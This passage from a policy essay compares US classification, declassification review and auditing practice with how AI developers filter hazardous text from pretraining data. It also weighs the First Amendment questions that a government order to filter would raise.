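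Agencies can obtain an exemption from the deadline. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) explains that the appeals panel can allow specific information to stay secret for another 25 years. With the panel's approval, an agency can also write that exemption into a classification guide if the information is still in active use. Employees then apply the longer period from the start, so a record created in 2026 could remain secret until 2076 instead of 2051. Agencies do not need the panel's approval to do this for human sources or for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, which are the closest counterpart to what a hazard filter removes.

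People who appeal for an earlier release face a long wait. In fiscal year 2024 the appeals panel decided 14 such appeals, closed another 44 for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take

1,200 / (14 + 44 − 34) = 50 years

Reviewing documents is slow mainly because people have to read them. The State Department had too many old diplomatic cables for human review to remain sustainable, so in 2022 it began testing AI to help. ISOO reports that the department had reviewed 450,000 cables this way by June 2024. An AI developer already has software that scans its corpus, so it can review old deletions with far less work than an agency needs to review paper files.

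For a developer, the natural deadline is the next pretraining run. But a deadline of this kind works only if a deletion rule lapses when nobody renews it. A reused filter, like those OpenAI carried over from GPT-4o, goes on deleting the same kinds of text until somebody changes it. A developer could instead drop every term from its list unless an expert renewed it with a written reason. For a list as long as EleutherAI's, at two minutes a term, this would take about

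6,178 × 2 / 60 ≈ 206 hours

or five weeks of one person's work. That is a small expense for a company training a large model, though an expert would need longer for the difficult terms.

Fixed expiry dates suit secrets that become harmless with time, such as the route of a convoy. But a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may work just as well in 25 years, so for scientific knowledge an event is usually a better trigger for review. For example, if an equally capable open model that has the knowledge is released, continued filtering would do little to prevent misuse. The review should also add newly discovered hazards to the filter, which automatic declassification was never meant to do. A new rule cannot, however, change an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

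### High fences around narrow areas

A government can also reconsider a whole field at once. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the secretary of energy, began releasing nuclear information that her department had long kept secret, including the existence of 204 unannounced US nuclear tests. In 1995 she started a fundamental review of the department's classification policy. A group of experts led by Albert Narath, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, reported in 1997.

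They aimed to build "high fences around narrow areas", which meant keeping fewer facts secret and protecting those facts better. The review led the department to adopt part of this approach in the 1998 regulations described earlier, whereas most criticism of overclassification has not changed the rules.

Old records were released more slowly than the rules changed. In 1998 Congress became concerned that agencies were accidentally releasing Restricted Data when they declassified large collections, and required them to check records page by page unless the records were highly unlikely to contain such data. The narrower rules may have reduced the number of secrets, but reviewers still had to search the records for those that remained.

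A developer could hold a similar review by asking outside biologists to examine its whole definition of hazardous text. The biologists would need to see the list of filtered subjects and have the authority to remove entire subjects from it. But the review may not lead to a narrower filter. Anthropic found that removing only text directly related to weapons had little effect on what its models could do. Strict controls can protect a few files, but a model may learn much the same thing from the text left in its training data.

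### Who could audit a filter

Outside inspectors give agencies a reason to follow their own rules. In 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office visited five agencies and read 161 classified documents, 34 percent of which had errors or discrepancies. The most common problem was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. The inspectors had clearances, so they could check the documents without the agencies having to publish any secrets. But five visits a year is very few for a government that makes tens of millions of classification decisions.

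A developer could likewise let auditors see its word list and a sample of deleted documents under a confidentiality agreement. They would also need a sample of the documents the filter kept, to find hazardous text it had missed. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends that overseers be neither hostile to scientists nor responsible for funding them, because a funder may not judge its own projects objectively. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a similar conflict of interest. The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic was not a fully independent audit either, since the agency had supplied the indicators the program was supposed to detect.

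Developers can publish some evidence of a filter's accuracy, which lets outsiders judge the filter without seeing the deleted text. EleutherAI reported that its word list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. Once the test set included ordinary web pages, only 44 percent of the documents the list flagged were labelled hazardous.

EleutherAI released filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can measure the effect of filtering. A company could not safely do this if its unfiltered model were dangerous. But it could instead let an auditor test both versions on the company's servers and publish the difference in scores.

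### If the government ordered filtering

A company that filters its own training data raises no free-speech question under the US Constitution, because the First Amendment limits only the government. So far the federal government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, says the administration will collaborate with the private sector. The American Bazaar reports that the order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release.

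A law that required developers to remove listed subjects might be a *prior restraint*, a government order that prevents speech before it occurs. Courts are most suspicious of these orders. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A *classic* prior restraint forbids particular speech, and the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An *administrative* prior restraint requires a license or approval, and courts are more likely to accept it if the procedure protects applicants.

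The government could argue that a filtering order restrains no speech, because everyone could still publish and read the deleted pages and the order would affect only how a company builds a product. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a license to publish encryption software. A district court accepted that software could be speech, but Mark and Scher read the later appeal as not extending that protection to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. Weights are arguably similar to object code. The government could add that filtering would be part of a licensing system, with prompt decisions and a right to appeal.

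A developer could reply that the order singles out text by its subject, which free-speech law is meant to prevent. Choosing text for a corpus also resembles an editor's choice of pieces for an anthology. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people write with a language model's help, so an order that made models ignorant of a subject would burden those users. The government also could not easily point to a direct and immediate threat if the pages deleted from the corpus were still on the web. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the status of software under the First Amendment remains unsettled.

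That last fact helps both sides because it makes the restriction on speech milder but also less effective. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that a model gave people much more help than the pages themselves, and that neither a narrower filter nor screening users' requests would be enough. The *Progressive* case would give it limited support, since no higher court reviewed Judge Warren's decision and Morland's article was not yet public at the time.

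The government would also need authority from Congress, since Mark and Scher doubt that agencies could impose such rules under existing law. And it would have to decide how much of the list to reveal. The executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified process to determine which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough for the voluntary program. A secret standard is easier to defend when participation is voluntary. If developers faced penalties for leaving hazardous text in a corpus, they could object that nobody can obey a rule they can't read. The government could share the list with a few cleared employees at each company, but small developers and academic groups might have no one with a clearance.

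Restrictions on new biological data could be harder to defend in court than an order to filter public text. Publishing one's own measurements is ordinary speech, and Mark and Scher find broad precedent for protecting academic research. They expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, and the same reasoning could apply to pathogen data. The government's legal case may therefore be weakest for withholding unpublished data, even though doing so would protect far more than filtering text anyone can find.
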